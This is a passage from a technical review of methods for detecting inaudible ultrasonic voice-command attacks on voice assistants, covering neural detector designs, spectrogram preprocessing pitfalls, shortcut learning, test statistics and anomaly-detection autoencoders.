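| Stage | Outputs | Weights |
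|---|---|---|
| Dense layer, then tanh | 256 per frame | 41,472 |
| Dense layer, then tanh | 128 per frame | 32,896 |
| LSTM layer, then sigmoid | 64 per frame | 49,408 |
| LSTM layer, then sigmoid | 64 per frame | 33,024 |
| Dense layer | 2 per frame | 130 |
| Maximum over time | 2 per recording | 0 |

Each output of a dense layer (the patent's term is "affine") is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant. The tanh function then maps the result to a value between −1 and 1. Without a nonlinear function like tanh between them, two dense layers would be equivalent to one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. The first two layers treat each frame separately. They can respond to a combination of energy levels within a frame, such as strong energy near 0 Hz and weak energy at 6 kHz.

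LSTM stands for long short-term memory. An LSTM layer carries a set of stored values $c$ from frame to frame and updates them by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $g_t$ is new content, which the layer calculates from the current frame and its own previous output $h_{t-1}$. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1, calculated in the same way, that control how much of the old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much to pass on. This lets the network respond to changes over time. Roy and colleagues had to design a correlation between low-frequency energy and the voice, whereas an LSTM could learn something similar from examples. (Its outputs already lie between −1 and 1, so the extra sigmoid in the design squeezes them into a range of about 0.27 to 0.73. Later weights can stretch them out again.)

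The last dense layer has two outputs per frame, one for real speech and one for attack. The network then keeps only the highest value that each output reaches during the wake word. Suppose four frames give these results:

| Output | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Attack | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 1.05 |

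The recording is more likely an attack judging by the maxima, but slightly more likely speech judging by the averages. Taking the maximum suits a trace that appears only briefly, such as a muffled "s", but it also lets a single odd frame, perhaps from a door slamming, decide the outcome. A longer recording gives each output more chances to reach an extreme value, which is another reason to crop the audio to one short word.

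### Training and the threshold

For training, each example carries a label, speech or attack. A softmax function turns the two maxima, $z_s$ for speech and $z_a$ for attack, into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{e^{z_s}+e^{z_a}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_s - z_a)}}.$$

In the example above, $p_s$ is 0.29, so the network assigns a 71% probability to an attack. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which for one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the correct label. The cross-entropy is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.7 when $p$ is 0.5, and 4.6 when $p$ is 0.01, so it is largest for confident mistakes. After each batch of examples, the training software calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the cross-entropy, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the cross-entropy.

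In use, the design skips the softmax and takes the difference $z_s - z_a$ as its score. This difference is the logarithm of the odds in favour of speech, so skipping the softmax loses no information. The device accepts a wake word that scores at or above a threshold and rejects it otherwise. A high score here means genuine speech, the reverse of the suspicion scores used earlier. The example scores −0.9, so the device would reject it at a threshold of 0 and accept it at a threshold of −1.

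A manufacturer would do better to choose the threshold from error rates it measures on separate recordings than to default to 0. If half the training examples were attacks, the network's probabilities reflect that proportion, but in a home almost no wake words are attacks.

### Simulating the attacks

Intel's simulator reproduces the steps of a real attack in software. It takes an ordinary speech recording, typically sampled at 16 kHz, and raises the sampling rate to 192 kHz so that the file can hold ultrasound. It then modulates the speech onto a carrier, applies a filter that imitates the device's frequency response, and applies a nonlinear filter that creates the distortion. Finally, it removes the ultrasound with a low-pass filter and reduces the sampling rate again. The result is a speech recording with the by-products of an attack.

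The high sampling rate matters for representing the squared signal as well as the carrier. With speech up to 8 kHz on a 40 kHz carrier, the signal reaches 48 kHz, and squaring it produces components up to 96 kHz, the highest frequency that 192 kHz sampling can represent. The patent allows rates as low as 96 kHz. At that rate, the squared components between 64 and 96 kHz would fold down to between 0 and 32 kHz, partly overlapping the speech. A network could then learn to recognise this simulation error, which no real attack contains.

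Trella and colleagues do not simulate the sound's path through the air. They argue that the attack occupies a fairly narrow band around its carrier and that the acoustics of the path are unknown anyway. This is reasonable for absorption, since air weakens a 40 kHz sound by only about a decibel per metre. Omitting reflections matters more, because the wavelength at 40 kHz is under 9 mm, so moving a phone by a few millimetres can change how direct and reflected sound combine. The simulator also has no separate model of the ultrasonic speaker.

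Simulating attacks has an advantage over recording them. Each simulated attack is made from an ordinary recording, so the voice, word and room are the same in both and a network can't use them to tell the two apart. It might, however, learn to recognize the simulator's processing. The patent describes the two classes as the original speech and the simulator's output, so this could happen if only the attacks go through the filters and changes of sampling rate.

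Trella and colleagues checked the simulator only against their single recorded utterance, and only in two bands, 0–200 Hz and 4–8 kHz, where the trends were similar. They did not check the range from 200 Hz to 4 kHz, which contains most of the speech and includes the 500–1,000 Hz band where Zhang and colleagues saw a difference.

The patent describes a complete and plausible design, but it reports no test of the trained network and gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

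### What a 20-millisecond window can resolve

McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, give 10 to 30 milliseconds as the usual window for audible sound. Successive windows overlap, often by half. A window of length $T$ separates frequencies into bins spaced $1/T$ apart, so a short window gives good timing but coarse frequencies:

| Window | Bin spacing | Bins from 0 to 50 Hz | Share of a 5 Hz cycle |
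|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 100 Hz | 1 | 5% |
| 20 ms | 50 Hz | 2 | 10% |
| 32 ms | 31.25 Hz | 2 | 16% |
| 200 ms | 5 Hz | 11 | 100% |

With a 20-millisecond window, all the evidence below 50 Hz falls into the bins at 0 and 50 Hz. Software usually fades each window in and out to avoid abrupt edges, which spreads every tone over neighbouring bins. With the common Hann window, a steady 85 Hz tone, the fundamental of a deep voice, appears in the 50 Hz bin only 3 dB below its full strength. A 5 Hz by-product that is 14 dB weaker than the voice appears in that bin about 19 dB below the voice's full strength, so the voice masks it. In the 0 Hz bin, the by-product is 14 dB below that level and the voice is 22 dB below it, so for deep voices the evidence is limited to this one row of the spectrogram.

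That row still contains a good deal of information. A 5 Hz wave barely changes in 20 milliseconds, so the lowest bin records roughly the height of the wave at each moment. With such a short window, the rhythm of the syllables appears along the time axis, as changes from frame to frame, rather than along the frequency axis. An LSTM layer is designed to learn such changes.

The row's appearance depends on whether the constant part of the signal has been removed. In the earlier example of a 200 Hz tone that swells five times a second, the slow part of $m^2$ runs between 0.005 and 0.405, so the lowest bin rises and falls once per swell. After the circuits or Intel's preprocessing remove the constant part, the wave runs between −0.16 and 0.24. A spectrogram records only magnitudes, so both extremes appear as strong values and the bin peaks twice per swell. A network trained on simulated attacks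 that keep the constant would learn the wrong pattern for devices that remove it.

Subtracting each frame's own average does much more harm. The average of a 20-millisecond frame almost equals the height of the 5 Hz wave at that moment, so this step deletes nearly all of the trace. Kaldi, a widely used speech toolkit, does this by default.

A detector could use a 200-millisecond window instead of a shorter one, or use both and produce two spectrograms. But a wake word of about 0.7 seconds would fill only three and a half of the longer windows laid end to end, too few to show brief events such as a muffled "s".

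### Mel scaling, pooling and normalisation

Many systems regroup the bins into bands on the mel scale, which approximates human hearing. McLoughlin and colleagues give the usual formula:

$$f_{\text{mel}} = 2595 \log_{10}\!\left(1 + \frac{f}{700}\right).$$

Each band is a triangle on the frequency axis, with full weight at its centre and none at its edges, and the triangles are evenly spaced in mels. If 40 bands cover 0 to 8,000 Hz, the lowest starts at 0 Hz, peaks at 44 Hz and ends at 92 Hz, so it gives no weight to 0 Hz itself. A mel spectrogram built from 50 Hz bins therefore keeps the 50 Hz bin but loses the 0 Hz bin, the only one in which the by-product outweighs a deep voice. Adding bands makes this worse, because with 128 of them the lowest ends at 28 Hz and contains no usable bin.

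Mel scaling obscures the other traces less. About ten of the 40 bands lie above 4 kHz, enough to show a broad loss of high frequencies. A folded carrier at 4.1 kHz would share its band with speech energy spread over nearly 600 Hz, so it would stand out less than in the original frequency bins.

Even without the mel scale, designers often shrink a spectrogram by averaging groups of two, four or eight neighbouring frequencies. Averaging the lowest four 50 Hz bins combines the by-product with the fundamental of most men's voices. McLoughlin and colleagues developed an alternative that uses the training data to set the size of each group, so that every group carries a similar share of the difference between classes. On a test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, it raised accuracy from 94.8% to 96.3% in light noise, and from 75.1% to 84.0% when the noise was as strong as the sound. The test included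 nothing like an ultrasonic attack, but the method seems well suited to evidence crowded into one or two bins.

Normalisation can erase traces too. Recordings differ in loudness and microphones differ in frequency response, so many systems subtract the average of each row from a logarithmic spectrogram. If $H(f)$ is a fixed frequency response and $S(t,f)$ is the speech, then

$$\log|H(f)\,S(t,f)| = \log|H(f)| + \log|S(t,f)|.$$

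The first term is the same in every frame, so subtracting the row's average removes it. This makes recordings from different microphones look alike, as intended, but it also removes a constant loss above 4 kHz and turns the steady line of a folded carrier into a row of values near zero. The changing energy in the lowest bin remains. Whether to normalise this way depends on which traces a designer trusts. The discarded traces are mainly those that depend on equipment, which may transfer badly to new devices anyway.

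The brightness scale also affects whether faint traces remain in the spectrogram. Suppose software stores it as a picture with 256 brightness levels proportional to amplitude. After the gentler of the two low-frequency filters considered earlier, a by-product 39 dB below the voice covers about three levels. After the steeper filter, it is 66 dB below the voice, which is less than one level, so it disappears. A logarithmic scale covering 100 dB would keep both, if noise had not already hidden them. McLoughlin and colleagues also warn that spectrograms must be scaled the same way in use as in training.

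### A spectrogram is not a photograph

Audio researchers have treated spectrograms as images so that they can use convolutional networks developed for photographs. A convolutional network slides small filters across the whole image, and each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge or a texture, wherever it appears. This works for photographs because a cat's position in the image doesn't change what it is.

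McLoughlin and colleagues point out that a pattern in a spectrogram keeps its meaning only when it moves along one axis. Moving it sideways means that the sound happens earlier or later, but moving it up or down can turn it into a different sound. This difference is crucial for detecting ultrasonic attacks, because a band of energy that pulses with the syllables is suspicious below 50 Hz but normal at 400 Hz. Enlarging a pattern changes both its duration and its range of frequencies, whereas in a photograph it only makes an object look closer. Some standard ways of expanding image datasets are also unsuitable for spectrograms. For example, flipping one upside down would put the low-frequency by-product at 8 kHz.

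The later layers of a convolutional network can preserve information about where a filter responded, but many designs lose much of it by averaging over the whole grid before the final decision. Intel's dense layers avoid this problem because each frequency has its own weights from the start. However, the network then has to learn similar patterns separately at each frequency.

A more minor problem is colour. Some researchers use coloured spectrograms because image networks are built for red, green and blue input. The colours come from the plotting software, and McLoughlin and colleagues note that MATLAB changed its default palette in 2014. Using them can triple the computation in the first layer without adding any information.

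The Fourier transform gives each frequency a magnitude and a phase, which describes the timing of its peaks, but ordinary spectrograms keep only the magnitude. The lean of an attack's waveform depends on the relative phase of a tone and its by-product. A 20-millisecond window separates a 200 Hz tone cleanly from its by-product at 400 Hz, so waveforms that lean upward, downward or neither way produce almost the same spectrogram. Intel's network therefore gets little information about amplitude skew, one of LipRead's three measurements. Trella and colleagues mention applying convolutions directly to the waveform as an alternative, which would preserve the skew.

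### Choosing a network

Trella and colleagues leave the type of network open, listing convolutional layers and simpler recurrent ones as possible replacements. According to McLoughlin and colleagues, convolutional networks for sound detection, alone or with recurrent layers on top, are generally good at local patterns, while transformers are better at connecting distant parts of a recording because they can relate any part to any other. A wake word is so short that connecting distant parts may matter little.

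Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data, so researchers often start from one that somebody has already trained for another purpose. In *MicGuard*, Liu and colleagues used WideResNet50, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They kept its weights fixed and used its intermediate outputs to describe their entropy maps, which they computed from spectrograms with 512-sample windows (32 milliseconds at 16 kHz). MicGuard is a normal-only detector, so its results don't show how a supervised one would perform. But Liu and colleagues also tried two other networks in the same role:

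| Pretrained network | Accuracy | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet50 | 99.37% | 0.60% | 0.90% |
| ResNet50 | 93.98% | 5.89% | 7.43% |
| EfficientNet | 92.41% | 7.53% | 8.19% |

At 20 commands a day, WideResNet50's false-alarm rate would mean one legitimate command rejected every five or six days, and ResNet50's about three every two days. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to width. WideResNet50 has as many layers as ResNet50 but more filters in each, so it describes its input in more ways. This explanation is plausible, but a single comparison on one set of recordings can't rule out others. Replacing the entropy map with an ordinary spectrogram reduced MicGuard's accuracy much more than replacing the network did. McLoughlin and colleagues, however, hold that a good architecture generally matters more than fine-tuning the input.

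MicGuard's network, which was trained on photographs, worked very well. The disorder it detects is a kind of texture and means much the same at 1 kHz as at 5 kHz, so it suits an image network unusually well. The result is therefore little evidence against the warnings about treating spectrograms as images, because such a network might handle a trace that matters only at the lowest frequencies differently.

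WideResNet50's size is also a drawback. It has about 69 million weights, more than 400 times as many as the Intel design would have with 161 inputs. The whole MicGuard system took 231 milliseconds per recording on a Huawei P40 phone, which is tolerable for a check after the wake word but too slow to run continuously on small devices.

Networks pretrained on sound seem the more natural choice. McLoughlin and colleagues name several, including the audio spectrogram transformer (AST), which cuts a spectrogram into small patches and compares them with one another. AST also labels each patch with its position, which a filter that slides over the whole grid does not do, so it can treat low and high frequencies differently. Some evidence suggests that the kind of pretraining also affects how a network responds to these attacks. Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues found that ultrasonic delivery made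 ordinary sound classifiers less accurate, though the drop was apparently smaller when their training had included learning to reconstruct the input.

Liu and colleagues did not include an audio network in their comparison. Anyone who tries AST will need to change its input first, because its published code uses Kaldi's default settings. These settings subtract the average of each frame and start the lowest mel band at 20 Hz, which removes most of the 5 Hz by-product before the network receives the recording.

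## What test scores do and do not show

A perfect test score can be weak evidence for a detector. The classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained for *DolphinAttack* made no mistakes, but its test included only seven attacks. If a detector catches a fraction $p$ of all attacks, and the test attacks are independent of one another, it catches seven out of seven with probability $p^7$. That probability falls to 5% when

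$$p = 0.05^{1/7} \approx 0.65.$$

The result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 65% (a one-sided 95% bound). By the same calculation, the results for the seven ordinary recordings are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 35%. At that rate, a household that gives 20 commands a day would have seven of them rejected.

Larger tests narrow the range of plausible error rates, but slowly. After $n$ trials without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about $3/n$. Showing that a detector misses fewer than 1% of attacks takes about 300 attacks without a miss, and showing that it misses fewer than 0.1% takes about 3,000.

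The test also used only synthetic voices, eight from one speech synthesiser and four from another, so it did not measure how often the classifier would reject a living speaker. Zhang and colleagues do not say whether the test voices had also appeared in training. Overlap would probably not have raised the score, because every voice appeared in both the attack and the ordinary recordings. A classifier that had learned to associate a voice with attacks would wrongly flag ordinary recordings of that voice.

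### One classifier for each device

The six inventors named on the Zhejiang University patent also wrote *DolphinAttack*. In the patent, Xu and colleagues criticise the earlier test for covering one command on one device. Their own test used 100 ordinary recordings and 100 attacks, with 10 speakers. The classifier correctly labelled 98% of the ordinary recordings and 94% of the attacks. By the same kind of calculation, the true detection rate could be as low as 88.5%, and the false-alarm rate as high as 6.2%.

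Even those bounds are optimistic, since ten sentences from one person are more alike than ten sentences from ten people. All the test attacks used a 25 kHz carrier and the same phone model, the iPhone SE. Xu and colleagues do not say whether the ten test speakers differed from the ten in the training data, although TIMIT, the speech collection they used, has 630 speakers.

Because the distortion varied so much between devices, Xu and colleagues concluded that a single model for all of them would be impossible or inefficient, so they make new recordings of both ordinary commands and attacks on each type of device. Using the same device for both also prevents a classifier from telling them apart just by recognising the phone. It could get a perfect score that way if every attack came from one phone and all the ordinary speech from another.

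Collecting attack recordings can take many hours because an attacker can choose the carrier, the distance and the room. Playing 100 three-second attacks takes five minutes, but repeating them across six carriers, three distances and three rooms would produce 5,400 recordings, or 4.5 hours of audio, for a single phone model. For 24 models it would take 108 hours, all with one ultrasonic speaker. Each new model would need its own sessions, and so might an old one after an update that changes its audio processing. In *MicGuard*, Liu and colleagues call it infeasible to collect attack samples that cover every possible outcome, because the outcome depends on both the device and the type of attack.

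The patent's worked example may also break its own rule. Xu and colleagues made the attacks by playing TIMIT sentences through an ultrasonic speaker and recording them on the iPhone. For the ordinary class, they say they selected sentences from TIMIT but don't mention playing them to the phone. TIMIT's speakers wore a headset microphone in a quiet booth. If the original files went straight into the training set, the classifier could have learned to tell iPhone recordings from booth recordings. It might then reject the owner's real commands, which also come from an iPhone. The description may just omit the step of re-recording the ordinary sentences on the phone. The reported accuracy can't show whether this step took place, because the description of the test data doesn't mention it either.

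### What a classifier can learn instead of the attack

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, distinguish two reasons why a detector fails outside the laboratory. In domain shift, conditions change. A noisy room, for example, hides evidence that the detector was right to use. In shortcut learning, the detector relied from the start on the wrong evidence, which was an accident of how the data was assembled. Their experiments use synthetic speech, but the same accidents can easily happen with ultrasonic attacks.

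| Shortcut | How it could enter the data | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Attacks reach the microphone fainter than speech | Match the levels at the microphone; vary them at random in both classes |
| Loudspeaker | Attacks come from a speaker, ordinary speech from people | Play the same clips audibly through matched equipment; add live talkers |
| Room | The two classes come from different places or days | Record both classes in every room; hold out whole rooms |
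| Synthetic voice | Attacks use synthesised speech, ordinary recordings use people | Use the same voices in both classes; hold out whole speakers |
| Background noise | The attack equipment hums or hisses | Leave it running during some ordinary recordings |
| File processing | The classes differ in trimming, format or sampling rate | Put both classes through identical software |

Loudness is a particular risk for the Zhejiang classifier because several of its 11 features, including the energy and the average level, rise with the recording level. *Protecting Voice Controlled Systems Using Sound Source Identification Based on Acoustic Cues* (2018) describes a simple remedy, which is to scale every recording to the same peak. In a faint recording, this also amplifies the background noise, which then becomes another cue. Adjusting the playback volume so that both classes arrive equally loud avoids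 this.

The same work found that loudspeakers sound very different from human talkers and are easy to identify. A classifier trained on attacks from a loudspeaker and ordinary speech from people could therefore learn to detect loudspeakers in general. Testers could check for this by playing the attack clips as audible sound through an ordinary loudspeaker, from the same position, to the same phone and at the same level. A detector that flags the audible versions is responding to the playback, not the ultrasound. The comparison can't be exact because few loudspeakers reproduce both speech and ultrasound well, so using several ordinary ones would help.

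Playback can greatly alter the acoustic traces a detector relies on. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports tests of six synthetic-speech detectors on genuine and fake clips, before and after the clips were played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded with a microphone. The best detector's equal error rate (EER) rose from 10.6% to 24.8%.

To check for equipment noise, a tester could leave the ultrasonic speaker emitting a steady carrier while a person talks. Squaring a steady carrier gives only a constant in the audible band, so the recording contains no demodulated command. A detector that looks for the $m^2$ by-product should accept it. (One that looks for a folded carrier may reject it, and this would not be a shortcut.)

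#### The silence shortcut

The best-documented shortcut is the silence before and after speech. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) describes a public competition in detecting fake speech. In part of its data, genuine recordings had long silences at either end, while those from text-to-speech programs did not. One of the organisers' reference detectors had an EER of 9.5%. Removing the silences between words lowered this to 7.8%, but removing those at the two ends raised it to 35%. The organisers also scored recordings from the 2019 competition using only the proportion of silence, which gave an EER of about 25%, compared with 50% for guessing.

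Rubio and colleagues tested for the shortcut by adding four seconds of silence or noise to one end of each recording. For one of their models, this raised a combined measure of how serious the errors were to between 44 and 67 times its original value. Padding is a good test because it leaves the speech, and any traces of synthesis in it, unchanged. Removing everything below 2 kHz also made the model perform much worse, but the filter may have removed legitimate evidence, so that result is harder to interpret. Similarly, a detector of ultrasonic attacks that fails when everything below 100 Hz is removed may have been using the low-frequency energy that it ought to use.

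Adding more training data doesn't necessarily help. When Rubio and colleagues added a second training dataset with similar biases, the silences separated the two training classes even more clearly.

Applying the same processing to both classes during training works better. *VeriSpoof* (2026) describes a detector of synthetic speech that had learned several shortcuts from file processing. It labelled 12.4% of genuine recordings fake when half a second of digital silence was added, and 15.6% when they were amplified until they clipped. These figures fell to 4.0% and 8.4% after training in which genuine and fake clips received the same kinds of processing. Also training the model to identify the processing brought no consistent further improvement.

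### Choosing what to hold out

Testers normally keep some recordings out of training, and their choice of recordings determines what the score measures. Suppose ten people each record ten sentences on one phone, and software randomly assigns half the recordings to the test. Almost certainly, every speaker will appear in both the training and test sets, so the score will estimate performance on more recordings of the same people with the same phone. To estimate performance on a new speaker or a new phone, testers need to keep all recordings from that speaker or phone out of training.

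Results for each phone are also more informative than an average. *A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* reports that LipRead, when replicated in a quiet laboratory, succeeded more than 90% of the time on five phones but less than 63.3% of the time on four others.

Testing on phones and people absent from the training data is not enough if one ultrasonic loudspeaker produced every attack. A classifier that has learned that loudspeaker's quirks will still detect the attacks on a new phone and score well. Some test attacks therefore need to come from a loudspeaker, and ideally a carrier frequency, not used in the training data.

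Test sets need as much variety in ordinary speech as in attacks, but often have less. In the part of the 2021 competition devoted to compressed audio, the best entry had an EER of 0.24% on a preliminary set and 15.64% on the final one, which added unfamiliar fakes and genuine speech from unfamiliar sources. When the organisers kept all the fakes but used genuine speech only from the familiar source, the EER was 0.55%, so nearly all of the increase came from the unfamiliar genuine speech. Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* that test collections often contain a single style of genuine speech, such as clean reading, and propose testing against nine kinds. For a voice assistant, the ordinary speech should include children, people shouting from another room and calls over old headsets.

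The EER also leaves out errors in choosing the threshold, because testers set its threshold using the correct answers, which aren't available in a customer's home. In *VeriSpoof*, a version of the detector judged 92.9% of genuine Russian audiobook recordings fake when it used one threshold for all the test sets. The EER was never above 1.95% when each language had its own threshold. The scores separated genuine from fake speech well in Russian, but both kinds of recording scored higher than in other languages.

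### Recorded and simulated attacks

Simulating attacks, as in Intel's design, takes less work than recording them, but results from simulated attacks may not hold for real ones. The best evidence on this comes from audible replay attacks.

In the replay part of the 2021 competition, entrants trained their detectors on simulated replays, and the organisers tested the detectors on real replays recorded in nine rooms. The best entry had an EER of 24.25%. The organisers think the mismatch between simulated and real recordings may explain the difficulty. *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), which covers the previous competition, also reports substantial gaps between results for noise-free simulated replays and for real ones with background noise.

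The 2021 organisers then tested the same detectors on simulated replays. Most of the ten best did worse than on real recordings, and four scored close to a useless detector, including the one that had ranked second on real recordings. The fifth-placed entry, however, did better on the simulated replays. A simulated test can therefore mislead about how detectors rank as well as how good they are.

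A simulator of ultrasonic attacks has to imitate different things, including the ultrasonic speaker and the microphone's distortion, so its errors could be larger or smaller than these. Until someone measures them, it makes sense to use simulation to add variety to the training data and to change one factor at a time, such as the carrier, but to test on recorded attacks.

### How often an alarm would be real

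The chance that an alarm is a real attack depends on both the classifier's error rate and how common attacks are, which statisticians call the base rate. The owner of a device therefore can't work out that chance from the error rate alone, even if it is accurate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes ten mistakes that recur in security research. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) includes ignoring the base rate in its summary of those mistakes.

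Li and colleagues report an average equal error rate (EER) of 2.23% for their detector trained only on normal audio. At that rate, it catches 97.77% of attacks and wrongly rejects 2.23% of genuine commands. If a household gives 20 commands a day, the detector would wrongly reject about 13 of the 600 commands given in a 30-day month.

Now assume that one command in 100,000 is an attack. This frequency is invented for the example and is not a measurement. Among a million commands there would be 10 attacks, and the detector would catch 9.8 of them on average. It would also reject about 22,300 of the 999,990 ordinary commands. The share of alarms that are real is

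$$\frac{9.777}{9.777 + 22{,}300} \approx \frac{1}{2{,}280}.$$

At this rate, the household would face one attack every 13.7 years and about 2,230 false alarms over the same period. Other assumptions give very different results. The table keeps the detection rate at 97.77%, which is a favorable assumption for the lower false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per month | Real alarms if 1 command in 1,000 is an attack | If 1 in 100,000 | If 1 in 10 million |
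|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23% | 13 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 2,280 | 1 in 228,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 103 | 1 in 10,200 |
| 0.01% | 0.06 | 1 in 1.1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,020 |

The detector is still useful because it stops 97.77% of attacks, however rare they are. But a single alarm is poor evidence of an attack, so locking the phone or warning the owner of an intruder would usually be a mistake. Asking the owner to repeat or confirm the command is much less disruptive.

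Repeating a rejected command works only if false alarms occur at random. An average false-alarm rate of 2.23% could mean that everybody has an occasional command rejected, or that the detector rejects nearly everything said by two people in a hundred. A manufacturer can find out which by counting false alarms separately for each speaker, and this needs no ultrasonic equipment. To support a claimed rate of 0.01%, the manufacturer would need about 30,000 ordinary commands without a false alarm, which 1,500 volunteer households could supply in one day at 20 commands each.

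## Learning only what ordinary audio looks like

A normal-only detector trains only on ordinary commands, which are much easier to collect than attacks. Li and colleagues argue that attacks leave different patterns on different devices, while ordinary recordings share similar patterns of energy over time and frequency. A model of ordinary audio should therefore protect a device even if nobody has recorded an attack on it.

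Engineers use the same approach to detect machine faults from sound. *First-shot unsupervised anomalous sound detection for machine condition monitoring*, a task in the DCASE series of public sound-recognition competitions, requires entrants to train only on normal sound, because faults in real factories are rare and highly diverse. A factory can't damage its machines in every possible way to record the faults. Rarity matters less for voice attacks, because a phone maker can attack its own phones in a laboratory or simulate the attacks, as Intel's design does. The phone maker's difficulty is covering every combination of device, carrier, distance and room.

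### What the argument takes for granted

Attacks vary between devices, which is why Xu and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of device. But the $m^2$ by-product should appear to some extent on every device, so a supervised detector that learns to recognise it might also work on new devices.

It is less obvious that ordinary audio varies less. Ordinary audio includes whispering children, people shouting over a fan, and calls through old headsets that carry nothing above 4 kHz. If the training data lacks one of these, a normal-only detector may find it as suspicious as an attack. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, describe this trade-off for systems that monitor computer networks. Training on normal data alone makes a detector immune to changes in what attackers do, they argue, but changes in normal behaviour then do more harm. ("Immune"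 is a little strong, since an attacker might still find a method that leaves fewer traces.)

Attacks must also differ from ordinary audio more than ordinary recordings differ from one another. According to *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (2025), many detectors of unusual sounds rely on a version of this assumption, that anomalies differ substantially from normal examples in the features a network computes.

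A small trace in one part of the spectrogram may not meet that condition. Suppose a detector averages its squared error over 161 frequency rows, and ordinary speech has an error of about 4 in each. An attack that raises only the lowest row's error, to 100, moves the average from 4 to just 4.6. Two ordinary speakers could easily differ by that much. A supervised detector can learn from labelled attacks to give the lowest row more weight, but a normal-only detector has no attacks to learn from. It needs attacks that disturb much of the spectrogram, or a representation of sound that makes the disturbance larger.

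### Compressing and rebuilding

Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues made an early attempt at this kind of detection with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Its encoder reduced each spectrogram from 4,040 numbers to 105, and its decoder rebuilt the spectrogram from those 105. Training minimises the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version. Since 105 numbers can't preserve every detail, the network learns to keep what its training examples have in common, so it should rebuild unfamiliar sounds less accurately.

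The researchers used two small sets of recordings. One contained 30 clips of speech from Google's AudioSet, 15 by men and 15 by women, each 7 to 12 seconds long. The other contained the words "wow" and "stop" from a collection of spoken keywords. They played every clip once through an ordinary loudspeaker and once by ultrasound, recording both versions inside a small box with the microphone 20 cm away. They used the audible versions as training data.

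This arrangement kept the words, voices and background noise the same in both versions, but the loudspeaker still differed. A model trained on one ordinary loudspeaker in a box could flag any other loudspeaker as unfamiliar, and the study had no recordings from a second ordinary loudspeaker to test this.

Kokalj-Filipovic and colleagues proposed two signals for detecting attacks. For the first, they used a variational autoencoder, whose decoder gives each cell of the spectrogram an expected value $\mu_i$ and an expected spread $\sigma_i$. If $x_i$ is the actual value, the suspicion score is the negative log-likelihood of the recording:

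$$-\ln p(x) = \sum_i \left[\frac{(x_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \ln \sigma_i\right] + \text{constant}.$$

This score is a reconstruction error scaled by how much ordinary recordings vary. An error of 3 adds 4.5 to the score where the expected spread is 1, but only 0.045 where the expected spread is 10. A modest error can therefore raise the score a lot where ordinary recordings hardly vary.

Their other signal was the entropy of a classifier's output, a measure of its uncertainty. They trained classifiers to tell men's voices from women's, or one keyword from the other. A classifier that gives 99% to one of two answers has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while one that gives 50% to each has an entropy of 1 bit. They expected ultrasonic delivery to push the output towards 50–50.

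In the test with men's and women's voices, the entropy of a conventionally trained classifier gave warning of an attack. Entropy gave less warning for a classifier whose encoder had first learned to rebuild spectrograms, because its predictions stayed closer to certainty. Log-likelihood still separated ordinary recordings from attacks. Results for the keywords were less consistent. In one case the conventionally trained classifier handled attacks better than the other, and the researchers called for more tests.

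Most of these results appear as graphs, without detection or false-alarm rates at any chosen threshold. The study calls them preliminary. The entropy signal might also cause false alarms, because a man with an unusually high voice might make the classifier's output as uncertain as an attack does.

### Replacing what the network heard

If an autoencoder's compressed form can represent many kinds of sound, the autoencoder may reconstruct an attack almost as accurately as ordinary speech. The reconstruction error then can't be used to tell them apart.

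Li and colleagues' detector, NormDetect, makes this harder by changing the compressed form before the decoder receives it. It first maps the features of a spectrum $x$ to a short list of numbers $z$. It then compares $z$ with a stored set of standard features, $e_1, e_2, \ldots$, which represent ordinary audio, and puts the matching features in place of $z$. The decoder has to rebuild the spectrum from this replacement. In the simplest version, with one closest match $e_k$, the steps are

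$$z = E(x), \qquad e_k = \text{the stored feature most similar to } z, \qquad \hat{x} = D(e_k),$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The score is the reconstruction error, the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. If $x$ is ordinary speech, a similar stored feature probably exists and little changes. If $x$ is an attack, the replacement discards whatever made it unusual, so the rebuilt spectrum resembles ordinary speech and differs from the input.

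A toy example shows the benefit and the drawback. It skips the compression and describes each moment of sound with two numbers, the energy below 50 Hz and the energy of the voice, on an arbitrary scale. The stored patterns (0, 4), (0, 6) and (0, 8) come from speech in quiet rooms. The last column adds a fourth pattern, (3, 5), from someone talking beside a fan.

| Input | Energy (low, voice) | Error if the network copies its input | Error with quiet speech stored | Error with the fan added |
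|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet speech | (0.5, 6) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Speech beside a fan | (3, 5) | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Attack | (3, 6) | 0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

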